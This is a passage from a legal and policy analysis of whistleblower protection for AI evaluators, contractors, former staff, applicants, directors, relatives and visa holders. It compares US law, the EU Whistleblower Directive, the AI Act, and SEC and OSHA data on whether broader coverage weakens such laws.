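The proposal would not protect researchers who test a public model on their own initiative. They have no special access, and although the developer's terms of service might count as a written agreement, the system they test is not "non-public". According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators are in this position. Sayidali and colleagues complain that independent researchers risk losing access or being sued, but the definition they had helped propose a month earlier would not protect those researchers.

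Social media companies have already cut off or sued outsiders who studied their platforms. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying their methods put users' privacy at risk. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hateful posts. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its speech.

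Whistleblower law is probably the wrong tool for protecting uninvited researchers. They usually learn nothing that the company has kept from the public, and can publish their findings without betraying a confidence. They mainly need permission to examine the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow established good practice. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But companies can still sue, and much AI safety research has little to do with computer security.

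Testing a model without the developer's invitation is easiest when nobody can cut off the evaluator's access to it. METR lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026 and worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

### Government testers

Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are federal employees, so the Whistleblower Protection Act protects them from retaliation by their own agency if they report a danger. They need less protection from the developer, which doesn't pay them and has little power over their careers.

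The proposal might not prevent the developer from ending its cooperation with the agency. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. But a government can threaten to buy from another developer, or it can pass a law that requires access. British testers have a similar advantage at home, though their government can do less to compel a company in San Francisco.

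### Enron's accountants

Congress dealt with outside reviewers after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and it emerged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had helped it mislead investors. Andersen had little reason to upset its client, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised colleagues on difficult accounting questions, did challenge some of Enron's methods, but the firm took him off Enron matters in 2001 after Enron's executives complained about him. An AI developer could get an evaluator's most troublesome researcher removed in the same way.

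The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a public company, or any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one, to retaliate against "an employee" who reports fraud. The law does not specify whose employee. *Lawson v. FMR* extended the act to contractors' employees, rejecting the argument of the fund managers being sued that Congress had meant only the public company's own staff.

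Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, thought this reading fit the law's wording poorly. A contractor can normally dismiss or demote only its own workers, so forbidding contractors to retaliate would achieve almost nothing if the law did not protect those workers. The mutual funds in the case, like most mutual funds, had no employees, so the narrow reading would have left nearly the whole industry without protected whistleblowers.

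She also relied on the Enron scandal. Congress knew that outside accountants and lawyers had taken part in the fraud, and that contractors' employees who tried to expose it had suffered retaliation from their own firms. Much of the rest of the act regulates accountants, auditors and lawyers, so it would have been strange for Congress to leave them unprotected when they spoke up. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result but thought the text was clear enough without speculating about what Congress had wanted.

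Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kennedy and Alito. Because the ban also binds a public company's individual employees, she wrote, the majority's reading would let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who worked at Walmart if the babysitter lost the job after saying that the parent's teenage son might have taken part in an internet fraud. A small firm that cleaned a Starbucks could face a lawsuit because one of its cleaners had reported a false invoice from an unrelated customer. She thought Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted a law that broad.

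The *Lawson* majority doubted that babysitters and gardeners would often discover securities fraud. It mentioned possible limits, such as covering a contractor only for its work as a contractor to the public company, but adopted none because people who manage a fund's investments were clearly covered under any of them. Lower courts have therefore had to decide where protection ends. Later in 2014, in *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to apply *Lawson* to a man who had accused his own firm of overcharging a public company, because the public company was the victim of the alleged fraud and had not committed it.

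The decision is encouraging for AI evaluators because it shows that Congress can protect the staff of an outside reviewer, and that the Supreme Court will take the reviewer's role seriously when it interprets such a law. But it would help neither the researcher with the missing results nor the labeller, because the federal AI bill already lets both sue their own employers. The dissent is a useful warning about drafting. An access-based law would exclude the cleaner and the babysitter, who have no written agreement to see an unreleased model, but it could still produce absurd cases if it covered every customer with a login.

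### Why auditors seldom get rewards

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Outsiders can qualify, which is one reason Sayidali and colleagues call the AI bills a step backwards. But the programme is much less generous to people whose job is to look for wrongdoing.

The SEC generally won't reward compliance staff, internal auditors, or outside firms hired to do compliance work or investigate possible violations for what they learn on the job. Accountants who carry out legally required audits face similar limits. The company or the law already requires these people to look for misconduct, so they would learn about it without a reward. The SEC also worried that a large reward might tempt them to report a problem to the government without telling the company, which would make companies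 less willing to investigate themselves.

Compliance staff can still qualify if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also qualify if 120 days have passed since they told the right people inside the company. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had reported a problem internally and seen the company do nothing.

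Since 1995, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has required accountants who audit a public company's financial statements to tell management about likely illegal acts and make sure that the board's audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company does not deal with it properly, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must.

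None of these rules about rewards lets a company punish the auditor. An AI law could likewise protect evaluators from retaliation without paying them for reports. An evaluator who could receive 30 percent of a large fine might be tempted to let a small problem grow, and a developer would have good reason to keep such a person out. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards, so the issue would arise only if Congress added them.

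### Would developers let fewer people in?

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill requires developers to give outsiders access to unreleased models. If evaluators gain a right to report their findings to the government, developers could respond by giving them less access. This is the most serious objection to protecting evaluators, because they can't report problems they never had the access to find.

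METR's experience suggests that the danger is real. METR let companies leave its spring assessment quietly and seldom pushed back on their redactions, partly to keep them involved. Companies that needed this much reassurance about a published report might well object to a private report to the Attorney General. Brundage and colleagues also suspect that evaluators feel pressure to soften their findings, because they depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

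On the other hand, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet while also giving up some control over what METR could conclude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review, though it did not even redact it. Developers want outside assessments partly because the public won't just take their word, and an evaluator who can't speak freely is less convincing. By October, Anthropic and other companies had also signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company that had signed would find it embarrassing to shut everyone out. But it could still choose the evaluators least likely to cause trouble, and one company's choices are weak evidence of how its competitors would behave.

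Anthropic kept control of the evidence, and a right to report might let METR's staff show the government what the company had redacted. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", but a confidential report to a regulator wouldn't help other developers unless the regulator leaked it.

Leaks are a fair concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that were caused by third parties. Attackers have also targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR shares the most sensitive facts only with the researchers who need them, and those researchers refer to unreleased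 models only by codename (*How We Protect Confidential Information*, 2026). Most of this risk comes from giving outsiders access, while a protected report adds one more copy of the information, in a government office that ought to be able to store it safely.

Legislators could make audits mandatory, as they are for the accounts of public companies, so that a developer worried about being reported could not refuse all outside scrutiny. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. The Great American AI Act draft also has provisions on audit bodies.

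Even if audits were mandatory, a developer could replace an auditor who reported it with a more obliging one. Enron was legally required to have an auditor, but it paid that auditor itself and got an obliging one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors or by requiring its consent before a developer dismisses one. Pooling fees would also reduce auditors' financial dependence on developers. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, so that no evaluator relied on a single company for its income. However, METR has no such income to protect and still worries about its relationships with developers. Mandatory audits would also leave out much of the most informative testing, which goes beyond what any current law would require.

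Developers are more likely to keep agreeing to voluntary testing if evaluators have only a narrow right to report. The law could let evaluators report serious dangers and violations to one or two government offices equipped to keep secrets, and leave their confidentiality agreements in force for everything else. It could also require them to tell the developer's board first and give it a short time to respond, except in an emergency. This would catch some of the evaluators' mistakes. In the example of the missing results, the developer might have been right that the two tests were badly designed, and a researcher with a few weeks' access could easily have missed why.

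During a waiting period, the developer also knows which evaluator is about to report it and can still cut off that evaluator's access. The ban on retaliation would therefore have to start when the evaluator warns the board. Otherwise, evaluators who warned the board first would be worse off than those who went straight to the government.

Auditors whose work the law requires could have a duty to report, like the one in section 10A. A developer could not ask them to promise silence, and would have less reason to treat a report as a betrayal. Imposing the same duty on voluntary testers would probably be a mistake, because developers might be less willing to invite them in if they had to report any serious danger they found, even one the developer was already fixing.

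## Should protection reach former staff, job applicants, board members and relatives?

A developer can retaliate against whistleblowers who are not its current employees. It can give a former engineer a bad reference or stop her from selling her shares. It can reject an applicant and warn other companies about him. A director may lose her seat on the board. A manager who can't punish a whistleblower directly can also dismiss her husband, or the colleague who helped her write the report.

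The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects former staff, job applicants, board members and relatives. It requires the 27 member states to pass national laws that meet a minimum standard. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act.

### Article 4 of the Directive

Article 4 covers people who learned of a breach "in a work-related context". Member states must include at least these groups:

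- workers, including civil servants;
- the self-employed;
- shareholders, managers and board members, including non-executive directors;
- volunteers and trainees, paid or unpaid;
- anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers;
- former staff, for what they learned in the job;
- applicants, for what they learned during recruitment or contract negotiations.

It also protects some people who have reported nothing, including "facilitators", who help a whistleblower to report, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. It covers organisations that the whistleblower owns or works for too.

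The European Union explains in the Directive's preamble that people need protection, regardless of pay or nationality, if they learn something through their work and depend for that work on someone who could punish them. The Directive doesn't cover ordinary complainants and bystanders because they don't depend on the company in this way.

This approach would solve most of the problems of the labeller in Texas, whose vendor let her go after the developer complained. If she worked in Lisbon and the scoring guide broke EU law, the Directive would let her report the breach even though the guide belonged to her employer's customer, because it covers any organisation she deals with through her work. Its ban on retaliation also extends beyond her own employer. Once she showed that she had reported the breach and then suffered harm, the court would have to presume retaliation, and whoever harmed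 her would have to justify their action.

The Directive is narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas but not reports of danger alone. But it also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording, and breaches that are very likely but haven't happened yet.

### An unpaid evaluator under Article 4

Suppose a salaried researcher at a non-profit in Berlin tests a model without payment from the developer, and discovers that the developer has hidden bad results in breach of the AI Act. Her salary makes her a worker, and she learned about the breach through her work. The Directive defines retaliation as any act or omission in a work-related context that causes unjustified harm because of a report. Cutting off her access to the next model could therefore count, since it could end her project, although the developer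 might argue that it can't retaliate against someone it doesn't pay. The preamble also counts refusing services to a whistleblower's organisation as retaliation. She and the non-profit would probably both be protected, even without the access-based definition that Gitau and colleagues want for the American bill.

But the non-profit should let her report in her own name, because only a human being can be a "reporting person", and an organisation gets protection through its connection with one.

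A retired professor who tests the same model unpaid, at the developer's invitation, is a harder case because he doesn't depend on the developer for a living. But he could count as a volunteer, and the preamble recognises that volunteers can suffer in other ways, such as damage to their reputation. He would probably qualify under Article 4, whose list is open-ended, but perhaps not under every national law. Someone who tests a public chatbot uninvited in her spare time looks more like a bystander.

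The Directive excludes more evaluators by location than by its definition of who is covered. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers that it protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. METR is in California and Apollo Research started in London, so many staff at the leading evaluators will have no protection under the Directive.

### The AI Act since August 2026

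One sentence in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". Protection for such reports began on 2 August 2026. On the same day, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the rules for those models. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

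Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would breach Article 55 of the AI Act. That article also requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Many serious dangers will therefore involve breaking the law, so the Directive's focus on breaches excludes less than a similar rule would in most American states. Models that a company uses only internally may be a gap, because Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether an employee could safely report risks that arise only from that use.

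*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July to simplify the AI Act, left the protection in Article 87 unchanged. But it postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, so for now employees have fewer breaches of those rules to report.

National law is a bigger problem. Only three member states met the December 2021 deadline for passing laws to implement the Directive, and the Commission opened proceedings against the other 24. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reported in April that all 27 now had such laws, but that none fully complied and the Commission had not yet taken action over their content.

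The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) found that several states had left groups such as volunteers, trainees, contractors or suppliers out of their whistleblower laws. A few had turned the open list in Article 4 of the Directive into a closed one, and some did not properly cover helpers, colleagues and relatives. Several had also failed to add EU laws that came under the Directive after its adoption, so states may also fail to add the AI Act.

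A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so she needs a national law that covers her. She could argue that Article 87 of the AI Act fills any gap in that law, because the Act is a regulation and applies directly, but few people would want to risk their careers on that argument before a court has accepted it.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is for people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models, or of an AI system that the Office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*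 (Pingen, 2026).

People outside the EU can also use the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on the channel's policies, notes in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that an employee in California who used it would get no European protection from retaliation. She would have to rely mainly on anonymity, which is weak protection if only six people saw the test result she reports.

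Even in Europe, a whistleblower's protection may depend on where she sends her report. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities, but the Commission found that some states had not explicitly provided for this. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, expected whistleblowers to be best protected if they reported to a national authority, which could then refer the case to the EU.

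Anyone may use a second channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it isn't anonymous and doesn't accept complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model developers. A third channel accepts complaints about those duties, but only from companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. If the retired professor doesn't count as professionally connected, none of the three channels is designed for him to report that a developer has ignored a systemic risk.

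### Former staff

Former employees often know as much as current ones and are freer to speak. A developer can't dismiss them, but it can damage their reputation, sue them or interfere with their shares, as OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened to do. Equity is a large part of staff pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent was equity. They think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity, but want the law to make this explicit.

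American law is inconsistent about former employees. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a man Shell had fired said the company gave him a bad reference because he had filed a discrimination complaint. The Supreme Court held that "employees" in the federal discrimination law included former ones, partly because employers could otherwise deter complaints by threatening to retaliate after employment ended.

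Lower courts have disagreed about whether the same reasoning applies to the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. Debbi Potts, a former college director, had resigned and agreed not to disparage the college, which sued her after she complained to its accreditor. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against her, holding that the act covered only retaliation during employment. In 2021 another appeals court took the opposite view in the case of a doctor who said his old hospital had undermined his applications for other jobs.

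The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and New York's section 740 both avoid this dispute by naming former employees. Section 740 also forbids employers from harming a former employee's future job prospects. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 expressly protects someone who reports only after leaving.

Excluding former staff would give developers a reason to dismiss people before they report. The main argument against covering former staff is that their information gets old and some of them now work for competitors. Someone who left two years ago may not know that the developer has fixed the problem. But she would still need reasonable grounds for her belief, and a regulator can easily check whether her information is current.

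### Job applicants

Few applicants learn much about the dangers of a company's work, but a candidate for a safety job might see an unreleased model during a trial task, or hear in an interview that the company skips tests when rushed. The Directive would protect candidates who reported what they learned.

Protection matters more to people who blew the whistle in their last job and now need another. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an informal blacklist could shut a specialist out of the field. The Directive bans industry-wide blacklisting, whether by formal or informal agreement. California bars employers from punishing an employee for a report made in a previous job, and separately bars former employers from using misrepresentation to block someone's new job. Neither California rule clearly helps a candidate whom a developer rejects because of an accurate account of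 what he reported. Federal rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act count applicants as employees, but the federal AI bill doesn't mention applicants.

The objection to covering job applicants is that companies reject most of them and seldom record exactly why. Under the Directive's presumption, a developer might have to justify turning down anyone it knew to be a whistleblower. American rules would demand less of the developer, since the applicant must first show that his report contributed to the rejection. Most applicants couldn't prove that, so covering them would probably produce few successful claims.

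### Directors and shareholders

A director may see more than former staff, job applicants or relatives do, and can lose her seat for asking awkward questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that Sam Altman had misled other directors to try to remove her from the board over a paper she had co-written, which criticised the company's release of ChatGPT. A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* that he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board. The dispute shows how a director can come under pressure, though a whistleblower statute might not have helped Toner because she wasn't reporting a breach of law.

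American courts don't usually treat an outside director as an employee, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect one.

Directors need less protection than engineers. They can demand documents, question executives and vote to replace the chief executive. They also owe the company duties of loyalty and confidentiality, which make it harder for them to go to a regulator. Reinstating a director would mean overriding the shareholders or whoever else appoints the board. A law could protect directors from lawsuits and the loss of fees when they report to a regulator, without limiting the power to remove them.

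The case for protecting shareholders is weaker. Outside investors seldom learn secrets about a model, and those who do can usually protect themselves better than employees can. Staff who hold shares already qualify as current or former employees.

### Helpers and relatives

If an infrastructure engineer tells a friend on the safety team about a server log, and that tip leads the friend to make a report, SB 53 does not clearly protect the engineer. The Directive would protect the engineer as a colleague who could suffer retaliation for the friend's report, and perhaps also as a facilitator.

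The Directive protects helpers only if they assist in a work-related context, and it says their help should be confidential. A developer might fear that protecting helpers would encourage staff to pass secrets to anyone who claimed to be preparing a report, but these conditions limit that risk. Koivula and Koch note that organisations which support whistleblowers do not count as facilitators.

Relatives need protection mostly when they work for the same company. In *Thompson v. North American Stainless* (2011), an employer fired a man three weeks after learning that his fiancée, who also worked there, had filed a discrimination complaint. The Supreme Court let him sue because knowing that a fiancé would be fired could obviously deter someone from complaining. The Court declined to list which relationships count, but expected that firing a close family member would nearly always qualify as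 retaliation.

Section 1102.5 already forbids California employers from punishing an employee because a family member made a report. That rule covers only reports protected by section 1102.5, and SB 53 has no equivalent. If a safety researcher reports a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve a violation of the law, her husband in the sales department may have no claim if the developer fires him because of her report.

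It is hard to decide where protection should stop, since nearly everyone at a company is somebody's colleague. The Directive protects relatives only if they have a work-related connection with the whistleblower's employer or its customers. Ganz and Koch would protect close relatives and co-workers only if punishing them would reasonably discourage the whistleblower from reporting. That test is vaguer, but it follows the reasoning in *Thompson* and would exclude most distant relatives.

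### Staff on visas

An engineer on a work visa is an employee under every law discussed here, but dismissal could force her to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. Her husband and children may hold visas that depend on hers. A retaliation case can take years, and she may have to pursue it from abroad.

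Few whistleblower laws deal with the risk that a dismissed worker will lose the right to stay in the country. New York forbids employers to threaten to report a worker or her family to the immigration authorities, but a developer doesn't need to make that threat if her visa depends on her job, because dismissal itself limits how long she has to find another. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects foreigners on the same terms as EU citizens but gives them no right to stay. Holders of an EU Blue Card, a permit for skilled workers, generally have three to six months to find new work.

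Ganz and Koch propose temporary lawful presence for whistleblowers if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place. This would give them time to bring a case, but the test is too strict. An engineer whose belief was reasonable but mistaken could still sue for retaliation, yet she might have to leave the country. A better test would be whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated.

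The usual objection is that workers about to lose their jobs might make reports to stay in the country longer. A short, renewable extension would limit that incentive, and Congress has already accepted the principle for H-1B workers who suffer retaliation for reporting violations of the visa programme's rules. Federal law requires the government to create a process that lets these workers look for other work in the United States, but an engineer who reports a dangerous model has no such right.

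## Does covering more people weaken the law?

Adding any group to a whistleblower law, from labellers to job applicants, raises the same objection, that the law will work less well if it protects too many people. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of SB 53's sponsors, defended the narrow final version to San Francisco Public Press on these grounds. If too many people had protection, he said, the number who might "take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies" would be very high. He described the law as an attempt to balance public safety against the labs' concerns about trade secrets and disputes with whistleblowers. The trade groups that wrote to the Assembly in July 2025 had also warned that whistleblowers might abuse their protection.

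Two groups that supported an early draft, however, favored broad coverage. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, wrote that "the broadest possible scope of who can be considered a whistleblower" always best protects people, including the public. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had wanted the protections to be "fairly broad and fairly standard".

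Ewen, Gandhi and the trade groups seem to have offered no figures. Ewen's "always" would be right only if extra reports took up none of officials' limited time. Gandhi gave no reason to think that many people would abuse the law. His worry and the trade groups' also combine several claims that need separate evidence: extra reports might make the good ones harder to find, people who know less might make worse reports, poor performers might use the law to protect their jobs, and secrets might leak. A broad bill might also fail to pass, which would leave everyone unprotected.

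### Do extra reports bury the good ones?

The SEC's whistleblower programme is a good place to look for this problem because it accepts tips from people inside or outside a company and pays for the best ones. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) reports 12,322 tips in fiscal year 2022, 18,354 in 2023 and about 24,980 in 2024. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 in 2025.

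Two people account for most of the growth in tips up to 2024. According to another law firm, Carlton Fields, they sent about 7,000 tips in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, while everyone else sent about 11,000 each year. In 2025 the same two sent about 12,000, which leaves roughly 15,000 from everyone else, so tips from other people seem to have increased that year.

Twelve thousand tips from two senders are much easier to handle than the same number from many different people, because an official who has read a few hundred knows what to expect. A narrower whistleblower law would probably not have stopped those tips. These laws protect people from retaliation by a company, and anyone can write to the government without that protection. A member of the public with a theory about a chatbot can write to California's Attorney General every day without risking a job at the developer. Narrow coverage therefore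 mostly discourages reports from insiders, such as engineers, who could lose their jobs.

The SEC has trouble sorting its tips. Beri and Baker cite the criticism that a team of only 30 to 50 people handles tens of thousands of them a year. But they credit the programme with recovering more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The SEC also still finds tips worth paying for. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counts 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the latest fiscal year, up from 48 awards the year before.

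Beri and Baker argue that false reports weaken a law mainly when they succeed. If a regulator often fined companies because of false tips, a company would expect to be fined whether or not it obeyed the rules, so it would have less reason to obey them. A false tip that an official reads and discards does not have this effect, but it does waste the official's time. If officials are too busy to act on true tips, people may stop sending them.

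In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch studied records from a large provider of whistleblower hotlines to American public companies. They found that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer government fines and major lawsuits afterwards, and to pay less in them.

This suggests that a large number of reports is often a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The study covers reports to management, which can usually check them more easily than a regulator. It does not test what happens when a law protects more people.

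### Sarbanes-Oxley before and after it widened

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act comes closer to such a test because its coverage has widened twice. The Dodd-Frank Act extended it to employees of public companies' subsidiaries and affiliates in July 2010, and *Lawson v. FMR* to contractors' employees in March 2014.

The 2010 change followed complaints from Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the original whistleblower section. Gitau and colleagues report that the senators objected to narrow readings by the Labor Department, which they said had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those whistleblowers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company itself. The exact number is unclear, and the figures come from politicians who wanted the law widened. But the episode shows that narrow coverage creates work too,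 because investigators and lawyers have to argue about who employed the whistleblower before they can consider whether anyone retaliated.

OSHA, part of the Labor Department, publishes yearly counts of the cases it opens and how they end. An outcome counts as in the worker's favour if OSHA found merit in the complaint or the two sides settled. The averages and percentages below are calculated from OSHA's counts and leave out fiscal year 2014, because the *Lawson* decision came in the middle of it.

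| Fiscal years | Who was covered | Cases opened per year | Ended in the worker's favour | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Mainly public companies' own employees | 221 | 21% | 65% |
| 2011–2013 | Subsidiaries' employees too | 166 | 21% | 57% |
| 2015–2018 | Contractors' employees too | 168 | 20% | 51% |
| 2019–2023 | No further change | 106 | 20% | 58% |

In the other cases, workers withdrew their complaints or moved them to a federal court. OSHA began listing the court cases separately in 2011, which may explain part of the fall in dismissals.

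In 2014 some people expected *Lawson* to add to OSHA's caseload, according to National Law Review, but there was no surge. The share of successful complaints didn't fall either, as it probably would have if the newly protected workers had brought many bad cases.

These figures can't isolate the effect of coverage. Cases were already falling before 2010, from 291 in fiscal year 2005 to 231 in 2007 in an earlier OSHA table. Dodd-Frank also gave workers more time to complain, which should have increased the number of cases, and opened a separate route to court, which may have reduced it. OSHA does not say how many complaints came from subsidiaries' or contractors' staff. The low numbers in its 2019 to 2023 figures overlap with the pandemic. The safest conclusion is that two large extensions of coverage did not increase cases enough to show up in the totals.

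Complaints under a whistleblower law can rise quickly. OSHA opened one case under the law for railway workers in fiscal year 2007 and 384 in 2012. Congress had strengthened that law in 2007 and moved these disputes to OSHA, so many of them might previously have gone elsewhere. Despite the increase, about 24 percent of the railway complaints that OSHA resolved between 2012 and 2014 ended in the worker's favour, a slightly higher share than under Sarbanes-Oxley.

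A federal AI law would probably produce far fewer retaliation complaints than either example might suggest. Sarbanes-Oxley covers thousands of companies with tens of millions of workers but leads to only one or two hundred cases a year. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not limited to AI developers, so it could also lead to cases from banks and hospitals, but it would cover only reports about AI.

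The Labor Department may struggle with even a modest increase in complaints. OSHA's whistleblower programme had 145 full-time staff in 2023 but only 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The programme opened 3,352 cases under 25 laws in 2025, or about 29 per staff member, compared with about 22 in 2023. The department has proposed moving 38 of the 114 staff to a new civil rights office, which would take over every law except the one on workplace safety. The AI bill sends complaints to the Labor Department, so the new office might well receive them.

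Adding cases without adding staff can overwork investigators and make investigations worse for everyone. Johnson's *‘We haven’t done a good job’* reports that the Labor Department's inspector general estimated that 80 percent of OSHA's 2009 investigations under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, failed to meet at least one standard. Because so many investigations fell short, a dismissal is weak evidence that the complaint was bad.

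### Do people who know less report badly?

Some dangers take an expert to recognise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) argues that employees' technical understanding lets them notice risks that non-specialists would miss, but the draft it analyses protected every employee at covered developers.

A person who knows little about AI can still make a valuable report. Suppose a bookkeeper sees that a developer cancelled its contract with an outside testing firm in March, then in April reads the developer's announcement that outside testing is complete. She can't judge whether the model is dangerous, but she is probably a better witness to that contradiction than most of the safety team. An official could dismiss an unfounded report from her in minutes, such as a claim that the model had become conscious because it was polite to her.

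The most difficult reports to handle are plausible ones from people who lack context, such as a product manager who has seen one alarming test result but not the repeat test that corrected it. A reasonable-belief standard is meant to deal with mistakes, but it may exclude fewer of them than legislators expect. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, courts generally ask what a reasonable person with the same training and experience would have believed, so the law may protect a product manager who makes a mistake that a safety researcher should have caught. This is fair to the product manager, but officials will have to check some well-meant false alarms.

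No study seems to compare how often safety staff and other employees are right when they report a danger from AI. The share of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that succeed has stayed steady, which is mildly reassuring. But in those cases OSHA decides whether the company retaliated, and a worker can win even if the original report was mistaken.

### Poor performers

Someone who expects to lose his job has a reason to report a danger first. If the company then dismisses him, he can claim the dismissal was retaliation, and the company may have to settle or defend its decision in court. Extending the law to more people gives this option to more of those who expect to be dismissed.

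Filing a complaint with OSHA is not a very attractive option. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2018, OSHA found merit in 26 of the 2,044 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints it resolved, or about 1.3 percent. About another 19 percent ended in settlements. Some companies may have settled to get rid of a weak claim and others because they expected to lose, but the figures don't distinguish between them. The actual share of complaints that ended in a merit finding or settlement may be slightly lower. When GAO, the audit agency of Congress, examined complaints closed in 2007 under all the laws OSHA then enforced, it found that recording problems had probably inflated the success rate from about 19 to 21 percent.

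Being known as a whistleblower can also cost someone much more than a settlement brings in. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed from its Ethical AI team, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that a whistleblower is "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". She had earlier said she was terrified of never getting another job in technology. Anyone who made an opportunistic claim and wanted to work at another AI developer would take the same risk.

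Limiting protection to employees with safety jobs would not stop poor performers from filing reports to avoid being fired, because safety teams have poor performers too. In California, employees without safety jobs can already try this by reporting a suspected breach of the law. A selfish motive also doesn't make a report false, since many of the successful whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge.

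Gitau and colleagues' proposal that courts presume retaliation within 90 days of a report could make it easier for employees to use reports to protect themselves from discipline. An employee who expected a bad review in June could report something in May, and the company would have to rebut the presumption. Good records from before the report should be enough in most cases, but a small supplier may not have them. This problem comes more from the presumption than from broad coverage, though the drawbacks of each would add up if Congress adopted both.

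### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods are obvious examples, and unpublished test results may qualify. People who wrongly disclose a trade secret can be sued and sometimes prosecuted.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The act also allows disclosure in a court filing made under seal.

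This immunity covers any individual. To encourage employers to mention it in their confidentiality agreements, the act limits the damages they can recover if they don't, and this rule counts contractors and consultants as employees. Congress therefore already lets a freelance red-teamer confidentially give the government a company's secrets when she suspects a crime. Protecting her contract as well would make her more likely to use that right, but it would not create a new way for secrets to reach officials.

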